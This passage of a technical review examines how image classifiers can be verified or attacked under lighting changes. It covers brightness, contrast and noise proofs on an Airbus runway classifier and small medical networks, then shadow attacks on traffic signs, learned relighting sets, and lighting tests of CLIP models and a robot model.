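
A 33% increase in brightness from one edge to the other, like the one caused by the reversed X-ray detector, corresponds to a linear coefficient of ln 1.33, or 0.285. With noise of 0.2, a majority of 92.3% would be enough to certify it. The network would have to keep that majority while all the other coefficients also varied with noise, so each additional coefficient makes recognition harder, even though the formula stays the same.

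Smoothing can also account for the camera's power law if the classifier converts stored values back to amounts of light before it draws its random changes. Haze that adds a constant to the light is then an ordinary brightness shift, and the same proof applies, as long as the camera has not clipped or rounded the values.

### The vote and the network behind it

A smoothing certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the base network. The small network discussed earlier has a negative margin only for brightness shifts between 0.013 and 0.017, and a verifier would report that error. With brightness noise of 0.4, only about 0.4% of random shifts fall in this range, so the network returns the correct label about 99.6% of the time and the certificate covers shifts of more than ±1. Both results are correct, but the network used without smoothing still gives the wrong label at a shift of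 0.015.

The user therefore has to run the vote on every new picture. Li and colleagues report that certification usually takes less than 200 seconds per picture on CIFAR-10 and about 200 to 2,000 seconds on ImageNet. Korzh and colleagues use 1,000 copies instead of 100,000 and need about 1,350 seconds for 500 ImageNet pictures, plus 170 seconds of preparation for brightness with contrast. VeeP took 130 minutes per picture to verify brightness on AlexNet, but afterwards the verified network needs only one run per picture.

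The network affects the computing time of smoothing only through how long one run takes, and the proof works for any architecture, including networks with batch normalisation or other layers that are difficult for verifiers. This is why the method reached ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with certified accuracies above 60%. However, it cannot prove that a picture is unsafe. A small majority among the sampled predictions may mean that a harmful lighting change exists, or only that the base classifier performs poorly under the noise.

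Random sampling can cause errors in both certification and prediction. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of relying on an overestimated majority, so the expected number of such cases among 500 certified pictures is at most 0.5. The certificate also guarantees only that the correct label is the most likely one at every permitted setting. At the edge of the range, its probability may be barely above one half, so a vote over a finite number of random samples of the altered picture can produce another label by chance. A classifier that abstains when the vote is close avoids most of these errors but leaves some pictures without a label.

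## Noise compared with brightness: an Airbus runway classifier and small medical networks

A smoothing certificate holds for a vote over many randomly altered copies of a picture. An aircraft system may have time to run the network only once per video frame, so its engineers need a proof about the network itself. Elboher and colleagues used the exact solver Marabou to look for such proofs for an Airbus classifier, and compared noise, brightness and contrast on the same pictures.

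The images come from ATTOL, an Airbus project on autonomous taxiing, take-off and landing that recorded video on 400 flights over two years. Each is a grey crop centred on a single object, filmed from a taxiing aircraft and reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. A network with about 8,000 ReLUs labels each image as an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or no object. It classifies 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly (85.3%). Airbus does not intend to use this network in a product.

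### One extra input for brightness

The 1,024 pixels of a picture enter the network through 1,024 input neurons. For brightness, Elboher and colleagues put a layer in front that has the same 1,024 inputs and one more, b. Each pixel neuron receives its own input plus b, both with weight 1:

x_i′ = (x_i + e_i) + b, with |e_i| ≤ ε and |b| ≤ β.

Setting ε to 0 leaves only a brightness shift, and setting β to 0 leaves only noise. When both are above zero, Marabou checks the two changes together. Only the input bounds depend on the image, so the same network file works for all 1,145 images.

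The joint image set is a noise box swept along the brightness diagonal. It fits inside a noise ball of radius ε + β but is much smaller, because the difference between two pixels can change by at most 2ε, however large β is. A linear classifier loses at most ε‖w‖₁ + β|Σw_i| of its margin. In the four-pixel example with alternating weights and a margin of 0.4, ε = 0.05 and β = 0.1 leave a margin of 0.2, while noise of radius 0.15 reduces it to −0.2.

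Contrast needs a separate network for each picture, with the factor c as its only input. If the pixels also carry noise, the rule becomes

x_i′ = μ + c(x_i + e_i − μ),

which contains the product c·e_i of two unknowns. Elboher and colleagues note that verification algorithms typically support only linear operations, and they saw no immediate way to combine the two changes.

The obstacle disappears if the noise is added after the contrast change, because the rule is then μ + c(x_i − μ) + e_i, which is linear for a fixed picture. A proof for this version with the slightly larger noise radius (1 + γ)ε also covers noise added before the contrast change, since c·e_i never exceeds (1 + γ)ε when c is at most 1 + γ.

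### Thirty questions, about twelve runs

The study used five noise radii (ε) from 0 to 0.2 and six brightness limits (β) from 0 to 0.5, giving 30 combinations for each picture. A single query could run for up to 22,500 seconds (more than six hours), so the researchers wanted to run as few as possible. Increasing ε or β only adds pictures to the set being checked, so a counterexample remains valid for all larger values, and a proof remains valid for all smaller ones.

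The search starts with the largest noise radius and no brightness change. If Marabou finds a counterexample there, the same radius fails for all six brightness limits, and the search moves to the next smaller radius. If Marabou finds a proof, every smaller radius is also safe at that brightness limit, and the search moves to the next larger limit. The search therefore tests only combinations along the boundary between safe and unsafe ones.

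Suppose a picture is safe at noise of 0.05 for brightness changes up to 0.2, and without noise for changes up to 0.4. Three counterexamples, at noise of 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1, settle 18 of the 30 cells. At noise of 0.05, the search finds proofs for brightness limits of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 and a counterexample at 0.3. That leaves only the limits from 0.3 to 0.5 without noise, which two queries settle by halving, for a total of nine queries.

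Timeouts prevent some of these deductions, because an undecided query implies nothing about its neighbours. Marabou ran 13,231 times, about 12 times per picture, and the search deduced the other 59% of the answers. Over nine values of γ, the same idea becomes a binary search, which avoided 62% of the queries.

### What Marabou proved

The researchers also limited the total time per picture to 80 hours. The noise and brightness analysis exceeded this limit for 48 pictures, leaving 1,097. The table shows the percentage of these for which Marabou proved that the label stays the same.

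| | β = 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 100 | 97.8 | 95.2 | 92.3 | 90.1 | 87.3 |
| ε = 0.05 | 21.4 | 17.7 | 13.3 | 9.1 | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| ε = 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ε = 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

At the largest noise radius, 0.2, two pictures had a proof without any brightness change.

Marabou settled every query in the top row, so every picture there that it did not prove safe has a counterexample. For noise at ε = 0.05 without a brightness change, Marabou proved 235 pictures safe, found counterexamples for 325 and left 537 undecided. The share of safe pictures could therefore be anywhere from 21% to 70%. Even 70% is well below the 87.3% for brightness shifts ten times as large. For noise at ε = 0.1, 829 pictures have a counterexample, compared with 24 for brightness shifts of the same size.

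In the joint queries with ε = 0.05 and β = 0.1, Marabou proved the label for 194 pictures. A noise ball of radius 0.15 contains the same altered images, but only four pictures have a proof for the whole ball.

Elboher and colleagues describe the effect of brightness as minor, which is fair only for brightness alone. Without noise, even shifts of ±0.5 cause errors on only 139 pictures. With noise of 0.05, raising β from 0 to 0.4 cuts the number of proofs from 235 to 69 and raises the number of counterexamples from 325 to 533. The noise already removes much of the margin on many pictures, so a modest further loss is enough to change the label.

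The contrast analysis covers all 1,145 correctly classified pictures:

| Contrast limit γ | Proved, % |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96.3 |
| 0.2 | 93.0 |
| 0.3 | 88.1 |
| 0.4 | 82.3 |
| 0.5 | 73.3 |
| 0.6 | 59.4 |
| 0.7 | 42.8 |
| 0.8 | 26.9 |
| 0.9 | 21.0 |

Five contrast queries at the widest settings ended without an answer after about a minute, so the time limit did not stop them. Elboher and colleagues conclude that the classifier withstands contrast and brightness changes about equally well, but equal values of γ and β do not change an image equally. With μ = 0.2585, a contrast change moves a white pixel by up to 0.74γ, a black one by up to 0.26γ, and a pixel near μ hardly at all.

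Successful proofs for brightness alone took 70 to 84 seconds on average. For noise, they took 315 seconds at ε = 0.05 and 1,887 seconds at ε = 0.1, and these averages leave out the queries that never finished.

Across all 1,342 test images, certified accuracy is at least 80% for brightness changes within ±0.1 and 71% within ±0.5. The classifier mislabels 197 images at their original brightness, more than the 139 that the widest brightness range adds.

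The figures for wide ranges need some caution because the encoding leaves out clipping. A shift of −0.5 takes a pixel of average brightness from 0.26 to −0.24, which a camera cannot store. If all of a picture's pixels are below 0.5, clipping turns it completely black, so the network gives all such pictures the same label. That label is wrong for at least three of the four classes, so a proof at β = 0.5 for a dark picture from those classes does not hold for the stored image. Clipping affects the results for ±0.1 less, although dark pixels would clip there too.

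The classifier may still work in ordinary sensor noise despite its poor noise results, because Marabou can choose the direction of each pixel's change, while a sensor's errors are random. In a linear classifier with 1,024 weights of equal size, changes with random signs typically move the score only about 1/32 (one over the square root of 1,024) as far as the worst noise of the same size. Elboher and colleagues call the lower sensitivity to light reassuring, since weather, time of day and scenery are hard to predict and engineers can reduce some sensor noise in other ways.

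### Two medical datasets with the opposite result

DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam found more counterexamples under brightness shifts than under noise. They used 28-by-28-pixel images from two datasets in MedMNIST, a medical image collection. One contains chest X-rays with or without pneumonia, and the other contains skin lesions in seven classes. For each dataset, they trained a small convolutional network and a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons. Accuracy was about 83% on the X-rays and 69 to 71% on the lesions.

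They selected 20 correctly classified pictures for each setting and ran both Marabou and α,β-CROWN on them, for 40 runs per setting. The entries below list proofs, counterexamples and undecided runs, in that order. Changes are in grey levels (steps of 1/255).

| Network | Weaker noise | Stronger noise | Brightness ±5 | Brightness ±10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, fully connected | ±1: 40, 0, 0 | ±3: 34, 6, 0 | 34, 6, 0 | 30, 10, 0 |
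| X-rays, convolutional | ±1: 40, 0, 0 | ±3: 38, 1, 1 | 31, 4, 5 | 6, 19, 15 |
| Lesions, fully connected | ±3: 38, 2, 0 | ±5: 34, 6, 0 | 33, 7, 0 | 26, 13, 1 |
| Lesions, convolutional | ±3: 20, 10, 10 | ±5: 4, 14, 22 | 8, 21, 11 | 0, 26, 14 |

Brightness changes account for 106 of the 145 counterexamples, but in most comparisons the brightness range was wider than the noise radius. Only the lesion networks were tested with both changes limited to five levels. At that limit, every permitted brightness shift is also permitted noise, so if both are tested on the same pictures, brightness cannot truly have counterexamples on more of them than noise.

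On the convolutional lesion network, brightness produced 21 counterexamples and noise 14, even though any picture that fails under brightness must also fail under noise. Undecided runs can explain the difference, because noise left 22 runs open and brightness left 11. If both tests used the same pictures, the brightness counterexamples could have settled some of the open noise runs. As expected, more runs ended in proofs for brightness (eight) than for noise (four).

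The fully connected lesion network had no undecided runs, yet it has seven counterexamples under brightness and six under noise. The tests may have used different pictures, which the paper doesn't specify, or the encodings may have differed in some detail. A recording error is also possible. DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam report that the two tools agreed whenever both reached a decision, so with every run decided, each unsafe picture should count twice and the total should be even, not seven. Their comparison of the tools also implies 160 counterexamples overall instead of 145.

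They also conclude that brightness shifts are harder to verify. The two cells with equal ranges do not support this, since brightness left no more runs undecided than noise in either. Time limits also affected the results. Marabou had 120 seconds per query, compared with more than six hours in the Airbus study, and left 71 of 320 cases undecided. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of these, finding a counterexample in 62 and a proof in six.

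The convolutional X-ray network still appears more sensitive to brightness than the Airbus classifier. Shifts of up to ten levels (0.039) produced counterexamples in 19 of 40 runs on the X-ray network, while shifts of up to 0.1 did so for 2.2% of the pictures on the Airbus network. The ratio |Σw_i| / ‖w‖₁ roughly expresses this difference by comparing sensitivity to brightness with sensitivity to noise. If margins were linear and the ratio were the same for every picture, it would be below 0.1 for the Airbus network, because brightness of 0.5 does less damage than noise of 0.05. It would be above 0.3 for the X-ray network, because brightness of ten levels does much more damage than noise of three.

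The medical study is small, with only 20 images per setting, and DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam caution against strong statistical claims. It still shows that a network can be quite sensitive to a uniform brightness shift, so the Airbus result may not hold for other classifiers.

### Finding a runway in changing light

The Airbus classifier receives pictures that already have an object at the centre. But on approach to landing, a system first has to find the runway, and it outputs a rectangle instead of a label. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the Airbus classifier, extended the proofs to this task in *Verification for Object Detection* (2024).

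Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well a predicted rectangle fits the true one. It is the area the two rectangles share divided by the total area they cover, and it ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. A picture counts as certified if the IoU stays at or above 0.5 for every permitted change.

An ordinary verifier with a lighting layer first bounds the four coordinates of the predicted rectangle. The IoU formula contains products and a division, so a second step is needed to bound the IoU from those coordinates. Suppose the true rectangle measures 10 by 10 and each predicted side may be off by 1 in either direction. Bounding the areas separately gives an overlap of at least 64 and a combined area of at most 180, so the IoU is at least 0.36 and the proof fails. This bound is too loose because no single prediction can have both an overlap of 64, which requires a small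 rectangle inside the true one, and a combined area of 180, which requires a large one.

Cohen and colleagues avoid this mismatch by using the fact that the IoU rises whenever one side moves closer to its true position. The worst rectangle must therefore have every side at an end of its interval. In this example, the worst rectangle is 8 by 8, with an IoU of 0.64, and the proof succeeds.

They tested the method on a small convolutional network, using colour pictures of 256 by 256 pixels from simulated clear-weather approaches to Reykjavík's domestic airport. The table gives the size of each change and the share of pictures certified with symbolic bounds.

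| Change | Narrow range | Middle range | Wide range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.0004: 97.2% | 0.0006: 75.0% | 0.0008: 27.8% |
| Brightness | 0.004: 94.4% | 0.006: 86.1% | 0.008: 66.7% |
| Contrast | 0.01: 82.5% | 0.02: 58.8% | 0.03: 38.1% |

(The paper mentions 40 pictures, but the percentages fit 36 for noise and brightness and 97 for contrast, so the contrast row may come from a different selection.)

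The method again certifies brightness changes about ten times as large as the noise it can certify. Part of the gap here may come from the proof method rather than the network, because symbolic bounds are looser with 196,608 free pixel values than with one brightness parameter. The method does not search for counterexamples, so an uncertified image may still be safe. With IBP in the first step, the method certified no images.

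The certified ranges are very small. A brightness change of 0.008 is two grey levels, compared with 25 for the smallest brightness range in the Airbus classifier study. Even at 0.002, half a grey level, the proofs failed when the aircraft was far from the runway, with a guaranteed IoU of only 0.34 in one picture. A distant runway covers few pixels, so small errors lower the IoU more. An error of one pixel on every side can reduce the IoU to 0.64 for a 10-by-10 rectangle, but only to 0.87 for a 30-by-30 one.

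A landing system that estimates the aircraft's position also needs another network to locate the runway's corners inside the rectangle. Cohen and colleagues take results for such a network from an earlier study and use the smaller of the two networks' certified ranges for the whole system. Detection can be certified on all the test pictures for brightness changes up to 0.002, but corner finding only up to 0.00005, about an eightieth of a grey level.

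They call this combination naive, and it can overstate the guarantee. If each network is certified on 90% of pictures, the whole system may be certified on only 80%, because the two networks may fail on different pictures. A change of light can also move the detected rectangle, so that the corner-finding network receives a different crop from the one it was certified on.

### Lighting in European aviation guidance

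Cohen and colleagues do not specify at what distance a detector should be stable or how much overlap it should keep. Regulators approach such questions by considering the conditions in which a system may operate. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA (2026), told a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026 that developers should show reliable performance within a "declared operational domain", including through robustness testing. It also said that authorities should ask whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. The conference paper does not specify any image changes or numerical ranges.

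Developers must define an operational design domain for the machine-learning part of a system. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that this domain describes the conditions in which that part must work as expected and guides the choice of training data. Lighting can be one of these conditions. AIN (2024) quotes an example from the agency's concept paper, in which Daedalean's camera system for landing guidance is limited to hard-surface runways in "daytime visual meteorological conditions".

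These documents are not yet binding rules. In the 2024 issue of the concept paper, EASA describes its objectives as neither definitive nor detailed guidance. The agency published a proposed third issue in June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). EASA has also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the agency is moving towards separate requirements for different areas of aviation.

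According to Elboher and colleagues, EASA sees formal verification as a likely future way to show compliance, but notes that it is limited in scale and in the properties it can express. A condition such as "daytime" does not give a verifier any values for β or γ. Automatic exposure removes much of the variation in daylight before an image reaches the network, so the remaining range depends on the camera as well as the weather.

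The brightness and contrast limits in the Airbus study are round numbers that the researchers did not derive from measured light. Engineers could measure these limits by photographing the same objects at different hours and in different weather, then fitting a contrast factor and a brightness shift to each pair of pictures. Pixels that fit badly would show where this model of lighting is too simple, for example where a wing's shadow falls across part of a vehicle.

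## Lighting that no short formula describes: photographs, shadows and learned sets

A contrast factor and a brightness shift describe the difference between two photographs well only if the light changed in the same way everywhere. A low-order field also covers gradual changes across the frame. Many ordinary lighting changes are more complicated, and some researchers have begun to learn the possible changes from photographs instead of writing formulas for them.

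### What a factor, a shift and a smooth field leave out

A matte surface receives light from a distant lamp in proportion to the cosine of the angle between the lamp's direction and the direction the surface faces. If the lamp is 30 degrees off the direction of one face of a white box and 60 degrees off that of a perpendicular face, the two faces receive 0.87 and 0.5 of the full light. Moving the lamp by 30 degrees can swap these values. No brightness shift or positive contrast factor can do that, because both keep the brighter pixel brighter. A smooth field can brighten one side of the frame, but it cannot change abruptly at the edge between the faces. But every point on a flat matte traffic sign faces the same way, so moving a distant lamp multiplies the light from the whole sign by one factor.

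Cast shadows also have sharp edges. If pixel values drop to 43% of their original level at an edge, any continuous field must be wrong by about half the drop, or 0.28, on one side. Highlights on glossy surfaces add light in small patches that move with the lamp and the camera.

Coloured light is easier to include. A warm lamp might multiply the red values by 1.1 and the blue values by 0.8. Describing this takes three factors, one per colour channel, instead of a single contrast factor. The picture is still linear in these factors, so a transform layer could handle them without any new method.

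Saturation is a problem for any rule that starts from the recorded picture. Suppose two clouds are bright enough to produce values of 1.3 and 1.6, but the sensor records both as 1, its maximum. At half the exposure it would record 0.65 and 0.8, whereas halving the recorded values gives 0.5 for both. An image set computed from the overexposed picture therefore does not contain the correctly exposed one.

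### Shadows on traffic signs

*Shadows can be Dangerous* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2022) searches for shadows that make a network misread a traffic sign. It models the shadow as a triangle, using the coordinates of the corners as six parameters, and multiplies the lightness inside it by a factor k. It leaves the colour alone because, in 400 photographs with real shadows, the two colour values changed by only 1% and 10% on average. The average lightness factor was 0.43. Because lightness follows human perception rather than physical light, this factor removes about 86% of the light from a surface with a lightness of 80 out of 100.

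The search needs only the network's class scores. Shadows with k = 0.43 caused errors on 98.23% of American test signs and 90.47% of German ones, although both networks classify at least 99% of unaltered signs correctly. Weaker shadows, with k = 0.7, still caused errors on 72.71% of the American signs and 66.73% of the German ones.

Real shadows also caused errors. The network misread all 220 frames of an outdoor video of one speed-limit sign and 95 to 100% of the frames in indoor videos of four signs. The attack needs one strong light source, so it is much less effective in dim light or under several lamps.

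Zhong and colleagues also retrained the networks with a random shadow on every training picture. The share of signs that withstood the attack rose from under 2% to 41% for the American signs and from 10% to 26% for the German ones. Accuracy on unaltered signs fell by less than 0.1 percentage points.

These experiments provide no certificates, and the verifiers described so far could not easily produce them. A pixel switches from light to dark when the shadow's edge crosses it, so the picture is not a continuous function of the positions of the shadow's corners. If the outline is fixed, the only parameter is the factor that multiplies the pixels inside it, and the picture changes linearly with that factor, which makes verification easy. But a picture of 32 by 32 pixels allows about 178 million triangles with corners on its pixels, and each would need its own proof.

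### Learning the image set from pairs of photographs

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, let a network learn the rule that changes the light. The training data are pairs of photographs of the same scene under different light. The trained generator g takes a photograph x and a list of numbers z, called a latent code, and produces a relit version. The image set is

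S(x) = { g(x, z) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε },

where ‖z‖ is the Euclidean length of the code. The parameter set is thus a ball, as in many noise threat models, but the numbers in the code have no predefined meaning such as "brightness" or "lamp position".

Such a set could easily be wrong, so Wong and Kolter state two conditions for it. The first, the necessary subset property, requires that for a real pair of photographs x and x̃, the set around x contain a picture within a small distance δ of x̃. Otherwise the threat model misses a change that occurs in the world. The second, sufficient likelihood, requires that pictures generated from random codes come close to the real x̃ often enough. A set that meets this second condition is useful for producing additional training pictures.

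The generator is one of three networks in a conditional variational autoencoder. An encoder takes both photographs and outputs codes that describe the change between them. A prior network takes only x and outputs a range of likely codes. The generator reconstructs x̃ from x and a code. Training penalises errors in the reconstruction and differences between the encoder's codes and the prior's. The second penalty keeps the codes for real changes close to the prior's centre, so a ball around that centre can cover them.

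Wong and Kolter prove that both conditions hold if the two penalties are small enough. The theorem does not guarantee small penalties on a new scene, so they also measure the set's quality on photographs they held out from training.

The lighting experiment used a public collection of about 1,000 scenes, each photographed under 25 different lights, with 30 scenes reserved for testing. None of the 25 lights counts as the original, so training used random pairs of photographs from each scene. The photographs measured 125 by 187 pixels, and each code had 256 numbers. The radius was chosen by computing codes for validation photographs and measuring their norms. Half the codes had a norm of at most 7.35, three quarters had at most 8.81, and all were within 17.

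The closest picture in the set differed from the real relit photograph by 0.006 on average. If this is a mean squared error on pixels from 0 to 1, a typical pixel is off by about 0.08, or 20 grey levels. The picture may look realistic, but this error is more than twice the noise radius of 8/255.

The networks had to name the material, such as fabric or plastic, at every pixel. The table shows the percentage of pixels they labelled correctly on real photographs and under a gradient attack that searches for the worst code within each radius.

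| Training pictures | Real photographs, varied light | Attack, radius 7.35 | Attack, radius 8.81 | Attack, radius 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed light | 37.2 | 26.3 | 24.2 | 14.9 |
| Photographs under all lights | 45.2 | 38.0 | 36.5 | 27.1 |
| Random generated light | 41.5 | 35.5 | 33.9 | 24.7 |
| Worst-case generated light | 41.7 | 39.4 | 38.8 | 35.4 |

Training on the worst generated light gave 35.4% accuracy at the full radius, compared with 27.1% for training on the real photographs, but it was 3.5 points less accurate on those photographs. A developer who cares about typical light and already has pictures taken under many lamps would do better to train on those pictures directly.

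At radius 17, some of the attack's images have dark shadows that obscure the objects. A person might not recognise the material in these images either, so part of the remaining error comes from letting the attack choose from too large a set.

### From a ball of codes to a certificate

Wong and Kolter certify the network by randomized smoothing, adding the noise to the code instead of to the pixels. The smoothed network assigns each pixel the material predicted most often under this noise, and the usual formula σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A) gives the certified radius in the space of codes. With σ = 6.90, they certified 12.4% of pixels at radius 7.35, a radius that covers half of the real changes in the validation photographs. Without an attack, the smoothed network labelled 30.7% of pixels correctly.

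The noise is probably one reason for the low figure. Noise with a standard deviation of 6.90 in each of 256 numbers has a typical length of 6.90 × √256, or about 110, while the codes of real lighting changes have a length of at most 17. The network therefore classifies pictures made from codes far outside the range in which the generator learned to imitate lighting changes.

This certificate is also difficult to use on a camera. It compares votes whose random codes are centred on different points, but all the pictures come from the same original x. A camera delivers the picture already relit, so the classifier has to start a new vote from there. This new vote agrees with the one in the certificate only if relighting a picture twice is the same as relighting it once with the sum of the two codes. TSS and GSmooth rely on a composition rule of this kind, but the training of Wong and Kolter's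 generator does not enforce one.

A deterministic verifier avoids this problem because it proves a property of the network itself. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) places the generator in front of the classifier as a large transform layer and checks the combined network over a small set of codes. Most generators end in a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, but most verifiers expect ReLUs. Wu and colleagues therefore enclose each sigmoid between two straight lines and run the verifier Marabou. If Marabou returns a counterexample that the real sigmoid rules out, they add tighter lines around that point and try again. This refinement increased the average certified radius by 5 to 13% in their tests.

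They tried to certify 100 correctly classified pictures for each kind of change. For codes of length up to 0.5, they succeeded on 86 CIFAR-10 pictures for brightness, 77 for contrast and 11 for fog. These changes are mild, since at most 38% of codes drawn from the prior are that short, and fewer are if the code has several numbers. The classifiers were also much smaller than standard networks such as ResNet.

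The generator is unnecessary for brightness and contrast. Wu and colleagues created the training pictures with ordinary image-processing code, so the network learned to approximate changes that two ReLUs per pixel can reproduce exactly. The method is more useful for changes without a simple formula, but there were only 11 proofs for fog, compared with 86 for brightness, which suggests that such changes are also harder to certify. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) included a benchmark with a generator in front of a digit classifier, but that generator slanted the digits rather than changing the lighting.

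### Training on light learned from unpaired pictures

Pairs of photographs are hard to collect because somebody has to return to the same scene when the light is different. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) learned a lighting model from two unpaired collections of German traffic signs, one dark and one bright. MUNIT, an image-translation network, learned to turn dark pictures into bright ones that resemble the second collection. It separates a picture's content from its style and represents the style by two numbers. Changing these numbers produces different bright versions of the same sign.

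Robey then trained classifiers on labelled dark pictures and their generated bright versions, and tested them on real bright pictures from the ten most common classes. Accuracy was 65.0% with ordinary training on dark pictures, 67.6% with training against noise attacks, and between 74.8% and 82.0% with the generated pictures, depending on how the two style numbers were chosen during training. Robey describes the gain as 10 to 20 percentage points, but the gain calculated from the listed figures is 7 to 17.

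Training on five random bright versions of each picture gave the best result, while training on the most damaging version, found by gradient search, gave 74.8%. Like Wong and Kolter's results, this suggests that worst-case training is not the best choice when the test images are ordinary photographs.

Part of the gain comes from additional data, because the translation network had learned from bright training pictures, while the comparison classifiers had only dark ones. The lighting model also helped with signs from another collection, CURE-TSR. Classifiers trained on that collection's daylight pictures scored about 40% on night pictures without the model and between 60% and 70% with it.

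These are accuracy measurements, not certificates. Unpaired pictures also make it harder to check the lighting model. With a pair, a researcher can measure how closely the generator reproduces a particular real change. With two separate collections, the researcher can only check whether the generated pictures look like bright pictures in general.

### A generator and a polynomial are both models

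Wu and colleagues concede that the guarantee depends on the quality of the generator. A proof over the generated set cannot rule out errors under lighting that the generator never learned to produce. They argue that formal specifications commonly differ from reality in verification, often unavoidably, and recommend that people inspect the generated pictures and any counterexamples.

The reply is strong, because a polynomial field is also a model of light and can omit real lighting conditions. The fields in the VeriNetBF benchmark, for example, leave out the strong gradient from a reversed X-ray detector. Wong and Kolter's necessary subset property also applies to a polynomial, and engineers could test it by fitting the polynomial to pairs of photographs. A learned set might well fit better than a polynomial in scenes with cast shadows or moved lamps.

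The polynomial is still easier to trust. Anyone can read its limits from the coefficients, and those limits mean the same thing in every scene. A generator's behaviour depends on millions of weights, and on an unfamiliar scene it may leave out common lighting or change the object. If it changes the object, the verifier may report a counterexample that has nothing to do with light. A person can notice that error by looking at the image, but when the generator leaves out some lighting, there is no image that shows the omission.

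The learned set only approximates real lighting changes, so a proof for the set does not apply to real relit pictures that lie just outside it. To cover those pictures, the verifier would also have to certify a noise box around every generated picture. With a typical pixel error near 0.08, these boxes would probably be too large to certify on most pictures.

### Current classifiers under rendered and real light

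In tests, lighting still causes errors in recent models, though the size of the effect varies greatly. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, tested four versions of CLIP, a network that learns from captioned pictures and classifies a picture by comparing it with written labels. They describe the light with 12 parameters, which set the position, strength and radius of three sources. A separate image-generating network then relights the photograph to match. The table shows accuracy in percent on 300 photographs.

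| Classifier | Original light | Random light | Worst light found | Shadow attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 97 | 71 | 46 | 84 |
| Meta-CLIP | 98 | 81 | 64 | 82 |
| EVA-CLIP | 98 | 93 | 84 | 95 |
| OpenAI CLIP | 93 | 67 | 51 | 79 |

EVA-CLIP lost 5 points under random light, while OpenCLIP and OpenAI's model lost 26. Zhong and colleagues' shadow attack did far less damage here than on the small traffic-sign networks, although the pictures and classes were different.

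Some of the errors may come from the relighting network. A language model rated the naturalness of the original photographs at 3.65 on a four-point scale and the randomly relit ones at 2.24 to 2.56. Comparing the randomly relit photographs with ones relit to match their original light would show how many errors the processing itself causes. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) still treats this attack as the strongest earlier one of its kind.

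Simple changes also remain a problem. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large vision models from OpenAI and Meta under nine kinds of common edits, including brightness and contrast changes, and found them generally not robust. *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation* (2026) says that training on artificially altered light is effective but still leaves models less robust than humans. Another approach is to correct the picture before classifying it, which raised CLIP's accuracy by 9.9% under colour shifts and 4.1% under contrast changes in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025).

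The effects can be much worse when a model controls a machine. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) tested OpenVLA, which turns camera pictures and instructions into robot movements. In simulation, a spotlight chosen to cause failures cut its success rate on one set of tasks from 84.0% to 1.6%.

Photographs taken under controlled real light avoid the artefacts of rendering. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) introduced ImageNet-ES, a set of photographs of ImageNet pictures on a monitor. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) added a more varied version made from photographs of printed pictures. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), the monitor version has two room-light settings and the printed version has six. Each scene has 27 manual exposures under every light, plus five automatic ones.

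These collections would be a good test of the simple formulas. Room light reflected from a monitor adds to the picture, so a shift should fit the monitor version better. Light falling on a print is multiplied by the print's reflectance, so a factor should fit the print version better. But monitors and prints are both flat, so moving a lamp cannot change the shading of the pictured objects or the shadows they cast on each other.

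### Starting from image formation: camera motion

Another way to avoid an opaque generator is to derive the image set from the physics of the camera. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, did this for camera movement. When a camera views a flat surface from two positions, a 3-by-3 matrix relates the pixel positions in the two pictures:

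H = K(R − t·nᵀ/d)K⁻¹.

R and t describe the camera's turn and shift, n and d describe the surface's orientation and distance, and K describes the camera's focal length and image centre. An engineer can measure these angles and distances. The formula assumes that the lens distortion is known, the surface is flat, and nothing blocks the view. If the camera only turns, the scene does not have to be flat.

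As the camera turns, a pixel's value follows a complicated curve that a linear layer cannot represent. Durand and colleagues fit straight lines above and below the curve at sample angles. They then calculate the curve's greatest possible slope, which limits how much the value can change between samples, and move the lines outwards far enough to enclose the whole curve. The verifier Venus uses these lines as limits on the pixel's value.

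For sideways turns of up to 5 degrees, they certified 25 of 100 MNIST digits, 7 of 100 CIFAR-10 pictures and none of 100 traffic signs, although many traffic-sign runs hit the time limit. They also tested a network that reports whether a runway is visible. It had no robustness training, and they certified 16% of its test pictures for shifts of 10 centimetres and 1% for turns of 1 degree.

The same approach could work for a moved lamp. For a matte object of known shape, the cosine law gives

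x_i = ReLU(r_i·(n_i · s)),

where r_i is the reflectance at pixel i, n_i is the direction the surface faces there, and s contains three numbers for the direction and strength of a distant lamp. The products r_i·n_i are fixed weights, so this is an ordinary transform layer with three inputs and one ReLU per pixel, which turns surfaces facing away from the lamp black. It leaves out cast shadows, highlights and light reflected from other objects, and it gives amounts of light, so the camera's power law would need a further layer. It also requires the object's shape, which a single photograph does not reveal, so somebody would have to measure or estimate it for every scene.
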